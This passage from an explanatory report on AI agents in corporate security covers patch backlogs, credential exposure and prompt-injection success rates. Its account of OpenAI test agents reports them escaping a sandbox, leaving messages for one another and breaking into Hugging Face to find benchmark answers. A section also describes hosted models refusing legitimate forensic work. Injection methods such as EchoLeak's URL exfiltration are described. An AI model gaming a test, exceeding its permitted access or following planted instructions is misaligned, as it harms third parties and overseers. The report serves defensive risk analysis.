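Even there, the time saved may be modest. Suppose a company takes 43 days to fix a flaw: 2 to confirm it, 5 to rank it, 6 to write the patch, 10 to test it and 20 to wait for a chance to install it. An agent that confirms flaws and writes patches almost instantly would cut the total to 35 days. If it also cut testing to one day, the total would be 26. Twenty of those days would still be spent waiting to install the patch, because administrators are reluctant to interrupt a working system.

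Agents also make mistakes when they look for flaws. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a newsletter article, cites tests by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software. The tests scored tools by F1, which combines the share of real flaws a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Semgrep's own system scored 53% to 61% on flaws that let users do things without permission. A strong open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scored 39% with only a prompt. On the largest codebase in the tests, models averaged about 20%.

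An F1 score combines the share of real flaws a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. If the two shares are equal, a tool with an F1 of 57% finds 57 of 100 real flaws and adds 43 false reports. A tool with an F1 of 20% finds 20 and adds 80 false reports. Someone has to check every report. The tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better.

The software around the model greatly affected the price. With the same model, finding each real flaw cost 62 cents in Semgrep's system and $72.55 in another vendor's. Even $72.55 is small compared with the cost of a programmer's day, so what many companies lack is time to fix the flaws.

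### More known flaws than organizations can fix

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches, the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Tech Trenches puts the previous year's share for flaws at 20%.

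Meanwhile, Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of flaws that attackers were already using. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier according to Tech Trenches. Tenable sells software for managing such flaws and contributed data to Verizon's study.

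The number of listed flaws that organizations had to patch rose by nearly 50%, so fixing a smaller share of them did not necessarily mean doing less work. If a typical organization had 100 flaws to fix in the first year, it fixed 38. In the second year it had about 150 and fixed 39. On these rough figures, the number left open rose from 62 to 111.

An agent that only finds flaws would add to that backlog. If it found another 50 flaws and the organization still had time for 39 repairs, the share fixed would drop to about 20%. The Australian Signals Directorate also says that identifying vulnerabilities does not strengthen security on its own.

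Ranking flaws better can help even if the organization fixes the same number. Suppose attackers would actually use 10 of its 150 flaws. If it picked 39 to fix at random, two or three of those ten would be among them. An agent that ranked all ten among the first 39 would prevent far more harm than one that found another 50 flaws.

Faster patching, like faster triage, helps only if it finishes before the attacker does. Verizon reports that attackers using AI have cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. At the company in the earlier example, cutting repair time from 43 days to 26 would stop attacks that come between day 26 and day 43, but not an attack on the first day.

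Verizon's figures come from 2025, so they can't measure how well the repair agents of late 2026 perform. But they show that it is much more useful for a buyer to ask how many fixes customers have installed, and how long each took, than how many flaws an agent has found.

### How OpenAI's test models entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

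The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents that were meant to work separately began leaving messages for one another. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They closed the known route and resumed testing two days later. On July 8, agents got onto the internet again through a different flaw.

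The agents were looking for answers to the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. They got in using previously unknown flaws and credentials that people had left exposed online.

On July 11 the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In less than 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

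In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later summary of the damage. The company recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared connected to the benchmark or a related one.

The case also led to some repairs. The agents had escaped through flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and distributing software packages. OpenAI reported those flaws to JFrog, along with others its models found during the review. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight fixes credited to OpenAI in JFrog's new release, while Tech Trenches counts nine fixes in total and credits an OpenAI researcher with three. By either count, models helped find several real flaws, and JFrog fixed them within weeks. Customers that run their own copies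 of Artifactory still have to install the new release.

### Detection without a timely response

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits AI with detecting the intrusion. The company uses a language model to triage security data, and the combination of several signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face had stopped the agents and begun its investigation before OpenAI made contact.

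Two later accounts are less flattering and describe a failure to escalate the alerts. Both draw on the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that the software connected the signals but failed to get the staff's attention. Hugging Face's defenses had also blocked numerous attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* differs on whether the signals were connected, stating that they never came together into a single picture during the attack.

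Hugging Face's own list of improvements supports this, since it includes a change that gets serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company already had the triage model but had lacked a reliable way to reach someone. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company cut them off nearly two days after they first ran commands on its servers. If someone had responded within two or three hours, the agents might never have gained such wide access.

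OpenAI was even slower to detect the intrusion. In its first post, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but its technical report dates the alert to July 19, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. The two companies realized only then that they were investigating the same incident.

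### Months of evidence from one long weekend

The gain is clearer for the investigation. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

That estimate is plausible. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 17,600 actions, reading them once would take about 147 hours, or nearly four working days for a team of five. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, so much of that time would go to reading failed attempts. But no second team did the same work by hand for comparison, and the estimate covers only the log analysis. Three days after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face was still checking whether it had affected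 customer data.

The agents may also have made the investigation more complete. The intruders had disguised much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that were eventually found. Investigators decoded the rest with a language model's help. Completeness matters because an intruder can get back in with any stolen key that the company has not replaced.

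A company can reduce that risk without a perfect list by replacing every key that might be affected. Hugging Face began doing so as a precaution, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials as one of the measures that worked, along with the AI-assisted timeline. Rob Lee, who co-wrote it, writes for the training organization SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Even with faster analysis, the rebuilding was necessary because responders couldn't tell leftover benchmark code from real malware.

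Giving an agent more computing power may not improve its investigations. Tech Trenches describes a study, *Beyond Success Rate*, in which models with more computing power got better at hacking exercises but not at investigating incidents. Success in investigations depended on choosing the right searches and using tools carefully.

Agents are also safer as investigators than as responders. The newsletter also describes OpenSec, a February 2026 test in which four models handled simulated incidents that included text planted to mislead them. When the models acted, they all identified the real threat, but they often also shut down harmless systems. GPT-5.2 acted in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. A company could use such an agent to reconstruct an attack and let people decide what to disconnect.

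### Hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models that run on their providers' servers. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

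Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes how the team used the model in the investigation. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company's systems. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

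Refusals make a security agent's value harder to estimate. An agent may handle thousands of routine alerts well but refuse to help in the one serious breach of the year, when faster analysis is most valuable. The trials of triage agents would not reveal this, because reading a suspicious email rarely requires the model to analyze working attack code.

A company can find out in advance by giving the agent material from an old incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends running this test with real malicious files and keeping a local model as a backup. OpenAI and Anthropic run programs that give vetted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program after the incident. Lee doubts that companies can rely on getting an exception during an attack and advises them to test an open-weight model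 beforehand.

That backup is harder to set up for most companies than it was for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models and which already had the hardware and engineers. A company without them might spend the first days of a breach trying to get a model running. Unless it has prepared, it can't count on saving as much time as Hugging Face did.

### A test without the usual safeguards

The incident is weak evidence about how often an ordinary business agent would break into another company, because an agent that answers customers or sorts invoices works under very different conditions. OpenAI had removed safeguards on purpose, given the agents hacking tasks that may have been impossible, and let some of them work far longer than its products allow. An internal prototype trained for persistence did most of the damage.

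OpenAI later tested how much those conditions mattered in preliminary experiments on ExploitGym. Running the models with the software and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

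A hundredfold reduction is large, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If 20% of runs had attacked outside systems, the safeguards would cut that to 0.2%, or 20 in every 10,000 runs. These were hacking tasks, so neither figure applies directly to office work. OpenAI was also testing its own safeguards and has an interest in the result. The intrusion involved both the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, which was running with reduced safeguards.

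The case is better evidence about attackers, who can choose to run models without safeguards. The Internet Storm Center warned in July that OpenAI's account could also serve as marketing, but Hugging Face's logs independently record the intrusion. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. An organization could therefore reasonably raise its baseline estimate of the likelihood of fast, automated break-ins. To estimate the chance that its own agents will go beyond their tasks, it needs evidence from agents with similar safeguards, access and work.

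## Counting the exposure from agents' credentials and permissions

The invented company guessed that it had a 1% chance each year of losing an agent's access to a thief, and that the loss would cost $3 million. It can improve the cost estimate by working out what a thief could reach with each agent's credentials, which also shows which credentials are easiest to steal.

### Taking an inventory

Each step of the inventory depends on the one before:

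1. List the agents, including unapproved ones, and name an owner for each.
2. List the credentials each agent holds, including keys in settings files and tokens that an outside supplier stores.
3. Trace what each credential can reach: which systems, which records, and whether it can change them or only read them.
4. Record how long the credential stays valid and whether its holder can renew it.
5. Record who would notice if somebody else used it, and how.

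For the invented company, the result might look like this:

| Agent | Credential | Reach | Valid for | Who would notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-phishing agent | Its own identity | Reads reported emails, updates alerts | One hour, renewed automatically | The SOC, from logins at an unfamiliar address |
| Email assistant | A token from each of 300 employees | Reads and sends mail in 300 mailboxes | Until revoked | Perhaps the employee |
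| Note-taking app that a manager connected | The manager's token, held by the app's maker | The manager's calendar and files | Until revoked | Nobody |

Tracing a credential's reach takes the most work, partly because a tool's description may leave out some of what the tool can access. Agents often connect to tools through MCP servers, programs that follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a scan that flagged file access in 787 of 4,806 such servers (16%) not labeled as file tools. Many have a harmless reason for this access, such as saving their own data, so a flag doesn't prove that a server is flawed, but somebody has to check its actual permissions.

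An agent on a laptop may also be able to read credentials that nobody gave it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, add-ons that combine written instructions with code. Many agents run skills directly on the user's machine, where a skill inherits every privilege of the program that runs it. Those privileges can include access to cloud keys in ordinary settings files.

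Those keys can be numerous. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes data that a malicious software package collected from 6,943 machines. About 30% of them held more than ten credentials, and 5% held more than 100. Most were automated build servers, so an ordinary laptop may hold fewer. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked credentials, but even if its figures are inexact, an agent with one key of its own may be able to read dozens of others, which matters for the inventory.

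### Borrowed and separate identities

An agent can log in to a system under its own identity or under a person's. The choice affects what the agent can do and what investigators can learn afterwards.

An agent that acts under its user's identity can do only what that user can do. A junior employee's assistant can't open the payroll, but an attacker who hijacks an administrator's assistant gets an administrator's access. The log also records the agent's actions under the user's name, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the person or the agent deleted a file. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists this lack of attribution among four recurring failures in incidents involving agents' or developers' credentials.

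If the agent has a separate identity, the log shows which actions were the agent's, and an administrator can cut it off without locking anyone out. But an agent that serves 300 people needs enough access for anything they might reasonably ask, which is more access than most of them have. And unless the agent passes on the user's name, the log doesn't show who made the request.

An agent can also run on the credentials of the employee who built it. Everyone who uses the agent then acts with the builder's access and under the builder's name. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026), a guide to its agent-building product, lists this as a way for users to gain more access than they should have, known as privilege escalation. Copilot Studio uses the end user's credentials by default, and Microsoft warns builders who switch to their own.

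A better log records both the agent and the person it acts for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own short-lived identity and a token that names that person, the task, the permitted tools and an expiry time. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes checking every action against both the agent's identity and the authority the user delegated to it. When several agents work on one request, *SARC* (2026) also requires the log to show which agent planned an action and which carried it out.

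### How a confused deputy works

An agent with its own broad access might do things for users that they aren't allowed to do themselves. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, in which a user got a compiler to overwrite a billing file that the user wasn't allowed to change.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the example of an employee who wants to see everyone's salary:

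1. The employee, who has no access to the personnel database, logs in and asks the company's agent for all salaries.
2. The agent's login system confirms the employee's identity.
3. The agent queries the database with its own credential, which it holds for administrative work.
4. The database confirms that the agent may read salaries and returns them.
5. The agent gives the list to the employee.

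Both checks worked, but neither tested whether this employee may see salaries. The database log shows only a routine query from a trusted agent.

A confused deputy is more dangerous when it can change systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need. An outsider could try something similar through prompt injection.

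The limits on a task can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message contains a planted payment request. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential.

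Three common toolkits for building agents control which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether the agent may use a tool with particular details, such as a given amount or account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found this in the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out an instruction to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic supplied that instruction ready-made, so the test shows what happens once a model is fooled, not how often models are fooled. Developers can add the missing check, and the inventory should record whether they did, because an agent that can issue any refund creates much more exposure than one that can only refund up to $100 to the card that paid.

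### Permissions and keys that nobody removes

Agents accumulate permissions because people notice missing access but rarely notice surplus access. When an agent can't open a folder, its task fails and somebody asks an administrator to fix it, but nothing breaks if the permission stays after the task ends. Microsoft lists dormant connections with outdated privileged access as a common fault.

Old keys survive for much the same reason. Developers copy a key into several programs, then leave it alone because replacing it could break any of them. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked in public code and were valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Long-lived secrets also made up 60.4% of the problems that its credential-management product flagged for users. These figures cover software of all kinds, not just agents.

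Agents' tools often depend on the same kind of key. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets an administrator limit and revoke access without changing a password.

Some of these keys become public. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when tested. Some official setup guides had shown users how to put keys in those files. Nobody can calculate a leak rate from these counts without knowing how many settings files contained no secrets.

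The study of skills comes closer to measuring a rate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and the rest leaked credentials through carelessness. The most common mistake was debugging code that printed a key. Agent software passes printed output to the language model, so someone could get the key by asking the agent for it.

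At that rate, a company that installed 20 skills at random would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one that leaks. Companies don't choose skills at random, and the marketplace removed the malicious ones after the researchers reported them. A skill can also leak a key without anyone stealing it, so 46% isn't the probability to use in the expected-loss formula.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

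The theft from Salesloft's Drift in August 2025 shows how one stolen credential can open many systems. Drift is a chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers on their websites, and it held access tokens for the Salesforce databases that many of those companies had linked to it.

Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March through June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for customers' linked services. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst says a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to tokens for any organization linked to Drift.

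*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data and searched it for more credentials, such as passwords and Amazon cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20.

Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. Twenty-two is a minimum, since some victims may have had no reason to announce it, and the 700 may include organizations that lost nothing.

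The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its own case. The attackers first used the stolen credential on August 12 and spent several days studying how Cloudflare's Salesforce data was organized. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23. It found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text, of the kind customers sometimes paste into support requests, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

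An inventory that listed only Drift's access to support cases would have missed those 104 tokens. Tracing a credential's reach therefore includes searching the records it can open for other credentials, then checking what those can open.

The case also shows how much a narrower permission can limit the damage. The attackers took tokens for Drift's email feature too, but Google found that they had read mail from only a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for the accounts in a company that someone had specifically linked to Drift.

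After the theft, Clari/Salesloft told customers that Drift's genuine traffic should come only from a known list of internet addresses. An alert for Drift logins from any other address might have detected the attackers on their first visit. Such an alert works better for software than for employees, who log in from homes, hotels and phones.

### A broad, permanent token and a narrow, one-hour token

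Suppose a company's support agent works with a database of 500,000 cases, of which 50 are open at any time. Ten new cases arrive each hour, or 240 a day. A thief copies the agent's token and uses it until it expires or, if it doesn't expire, until somebody revokes it ten days later. The thief could then read this many cases:

| What the token can open | Expires after one hour | Works until revoked |
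|---|---|---|
| Every case | 500,010 | 502,400 |
| Open cases only | 60 | 2,450 |

The broad, permanent token exposes more than 8,000 times as many cases as the narrow one-hour token. Almost all of that difference comes from the narrower permission. Expiry barely reduces the exposure from a broad token, because a prepared thief can copy the whole database in minutes, as happened at Cloudflare.

Expiry helps more when a thief finds a token late. If a developer accidentally publishes a one-hour token and someone finds it the next day, it no longer works. A permanent one might still work years later, as many of the secrets in GitGuardian's retest did. But the one-hour limit only helps if the thief can't renew the token. OAuth systems often issue a refresh token that can be used to get new access tokens, and Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both access and refresh tokens.

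The cost falls less steeply than the number of exposed cases, because any theft has to be investigated. If each exposed case costs $5 and each investigation costs $200,000, theft of the broad permanent token costs about $2.7 million and theft of the narrow one-hour token about $200,000. The narrow token still cuts the cost by more than 90%, and the agent can do the same work as long as it needs only open cases.

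### Subtracting the access that existed before

These figures overstate what an agent adds if a person or another program would have held similar access without it.

Ordinary programs have long used service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites surveys by the identity-security vendor CyberArk that report several dozen machine identities for every human one. If an agent replaces a script and takes over a key with the same access, theft of that key is not a new risk. The agent adds risk because, unlike a script, it chooses its actions while running, based on inputs its developer never saw, and can delegate to other agents.

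Suppose the yearly chance that someone steals the key is 0.4% with either the script or the agent, and the yearly chance that someone manipulates the agent into misusing it is 0.3%. If either event would cost $3 million, the exposure with the agent is $21,000 a year. The agent adds only $9,000 of that, because the company already faced the other $12,000 with the script.

The same adjustment applies to the Drift theft. The published accounts describe attackers stealing tokens rather than manipulating the chatbot, and an ordinary live-chat product linked to Salesforce would have needed a similar token. A company that would have bought such a product anyway shouldn't count the whole loss against AI. If a company linked an outside supplier to its customer records only to get the agent, all of the exposure was new.

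Agents are harder to compare with human insiders. Employees can misuse their access for money or revenge, which an agent has no personal reason to do. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners compare a hijacked agent to an insider threat, because an attacker can use its legitimate access while it appears to work normally. An agent may also be easier to persuade than an employee. A clerk who receives an odd payment request might phone the supplier, but developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

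The amount of human access to subtract depends on how much people give up. If an agent takes over refunds and the company removes refund rights from 20 clerks, the number of accounts that can issue refunds falls by 19. More often, the clerks keep their rights so that they can handle exceptions, and the agent's access adds to the total.

GitGuardian compared how often public code changes leaked secrets when made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and when made by people alone. The agent-assisted rate peaked in August 2025 at about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 changes, effectively the same as for people. At that rate, a team that used the agent to go from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 would still leak about 26 secrets a month instead of 13, because it published more code.

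## Estimating the risk of prompt injection

An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal a credential, because the agent already holds one. Researchers have run hundreds of thousands of test attacks on agents, and the published success rates range from 0% to more than 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the tests count, so an organization has to know what a rate measures before using it to estimate the yearly probability of a successful attack.

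### Why models confuse instructions with data

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). Tokens are words or pieces of words. Developers can put markers around an email to show where it starts and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and an attacker can write similar ones.

Older software can solve a similar problem by separating commands from data. A website can send its database a command and a customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Language models have no such separation, and Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, point out that mixing instructions with data is part of what makes them useful. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a manual, the agent has to take instructions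 from a document. Training can make a model tend to prioritize the developer's instructions, but nothing in the software enforces this.

Planted text can work better when it resembles an ordinary request. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) ran 3,000 injection trials on models that fill in industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets and supplier quotes. With the most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, commands to override its instructions never worked, but telling it to change a correct fact to a false one worked in 45% of trials. People often ask for corrections, so such a request gives a model little reason to refuse.

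### Three conditions that make an injection costly

An injection can do the most damage when an agent has three things at once:

1. **Private data**, such as internal emails, customer records or keys.
2. **Untrusted input**, meaning any text that an outsider can write or change.
3. **A way to send or change things**, such as sending mail, opening web addresses or making payments.

An attacker can only inject a prompt if the agent reads untrusted input. If a hijacked agent can't send or change anything, it can only give a wrong answer, though that can still be harmful if somebody relies on it. An agent needs access to private data to leak it, but an agent that can make payments could cause a loss without that access.

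Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Attacks can also come through the descriptions of an agent's tools. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration in which a tool that supposedly supplied random facts changed its own description and got an agent to send out the user's WhatsApp history. The agent sent it through a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved.

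EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, combined all three conditions. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and when the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions then made Copilot put private data into a web address in its answer, and the employee's browser contacted that address automatically, without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

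EchoLeak therefore doesn't help estimate how often such attacks cause losses. But it is a useful warning for anyone taking an inventory, who might overlook an assistant that only answers questions because it doesn't appear to have any way to send data out.

### A public competition to hijack agents

The largest public test is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of 3.2%.

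Each participant chose a scenario and wrote text for one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the planted text had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

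The share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping systems (4.8%) than against those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

Unlike most attackers, participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent. But that bound applies only to attackers who are no better than the participants. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find injections. In OpenAI's copy of the competition, the model's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

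The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the criteria for hiding the attack in only about half of those cases. The most resistant models took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. An estimate for irreversible payments should start from these higher figures, because the company loses the money even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

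### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that faces 200 attempts in a year therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one successful injection.

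This calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real tests don't fit that assumption well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives similar figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen.

| Model | First attempt | Measured later | If attempts were independent |
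|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 attempts | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 attempts | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 attempts | Over 99.9% |

The formula overestimates the risk because successes cluster in certain scenarios. In the competition, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Suppose its 0.5% average came from a 1.4% success rate in those 13 scenarios and zero in the others. Then the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds would be about 94% in a vulnerable scenario, and the average across all 37 would be 33% instead of the formula's 63%. Neither average would be right for a particular company, because its agent resembles either the vulnerable scenarios or the safe ones.

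The attempts can also be nearly identical. In the competition, 63 successful attacks were small variations on one template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. If a model resists an email, a thousand copies of it are closer to one attempt than to a thousand. But an attack that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded. An attacker who sends one working email to 300 employees will probably hijack many of their assistants.

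The number of attempts in a company's logs can also be misleading, because attackers can practice elsewhere. OpenAI let its attacking model rehearse on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The model then attacked the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A criminal who rehearsed this way might leave hardly any failed attempts in the logs.

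### Fixed attacks and revised attacks

People wrote the attacks in the competition, whereas *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rewrite injections that mostly came from live websites. It tested seven models as web-browsing agents, each on the same 1,024 tasks. If the original attack failed, other models studied the agent's response and rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts in total.

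| Model | Original attack | After revision | After revision, goal: alter the answer | After revision, goal: change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
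| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Success rates for the original attacks (first column) are a poor guide to those for revised attacks (second column). GPT-5.5 did best against the original attacks, but revised attacks succeeded on it more than twice as often as on Sonnet 5. A buyer who compared models only on the original attacks would have rated Kimi K2 among the safest, although it was the easiest to break with revised ones.

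Sonnet 5's 30.7% can't be compared directly with Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the competition, because the competition's rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, while Sonnet 5's is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 64 attempts succeeded. By the formula above, 64 independent attempts with a 0.57% success rate have about a 31% chance of at least one success, and 64 with a 4.7% success rate have about a 95% chance. Both per-attempt rates fall within the competition's range of 0.5% to 8.5%, so the two studies don't contradict each other, though the match is partly luck because the models and scenarios were different.

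The second-to-last column covers attacks that alter the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend the wrong product. The last column covers attacks that change files, messages or other data in the test environment. This column is more relevant to an organization whose agent writes to its systems, and it also shows a much wider gap between the strongest and weakest models.

Using a different model would often not have helped. Sonnet 5 failed on about 314 tasks, and on 284 of them every other model failed too.

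### Results for newer models

Anthropic's September 2026 figures for Fable 5.1 show how much a result depends on the attacker. Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models. The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

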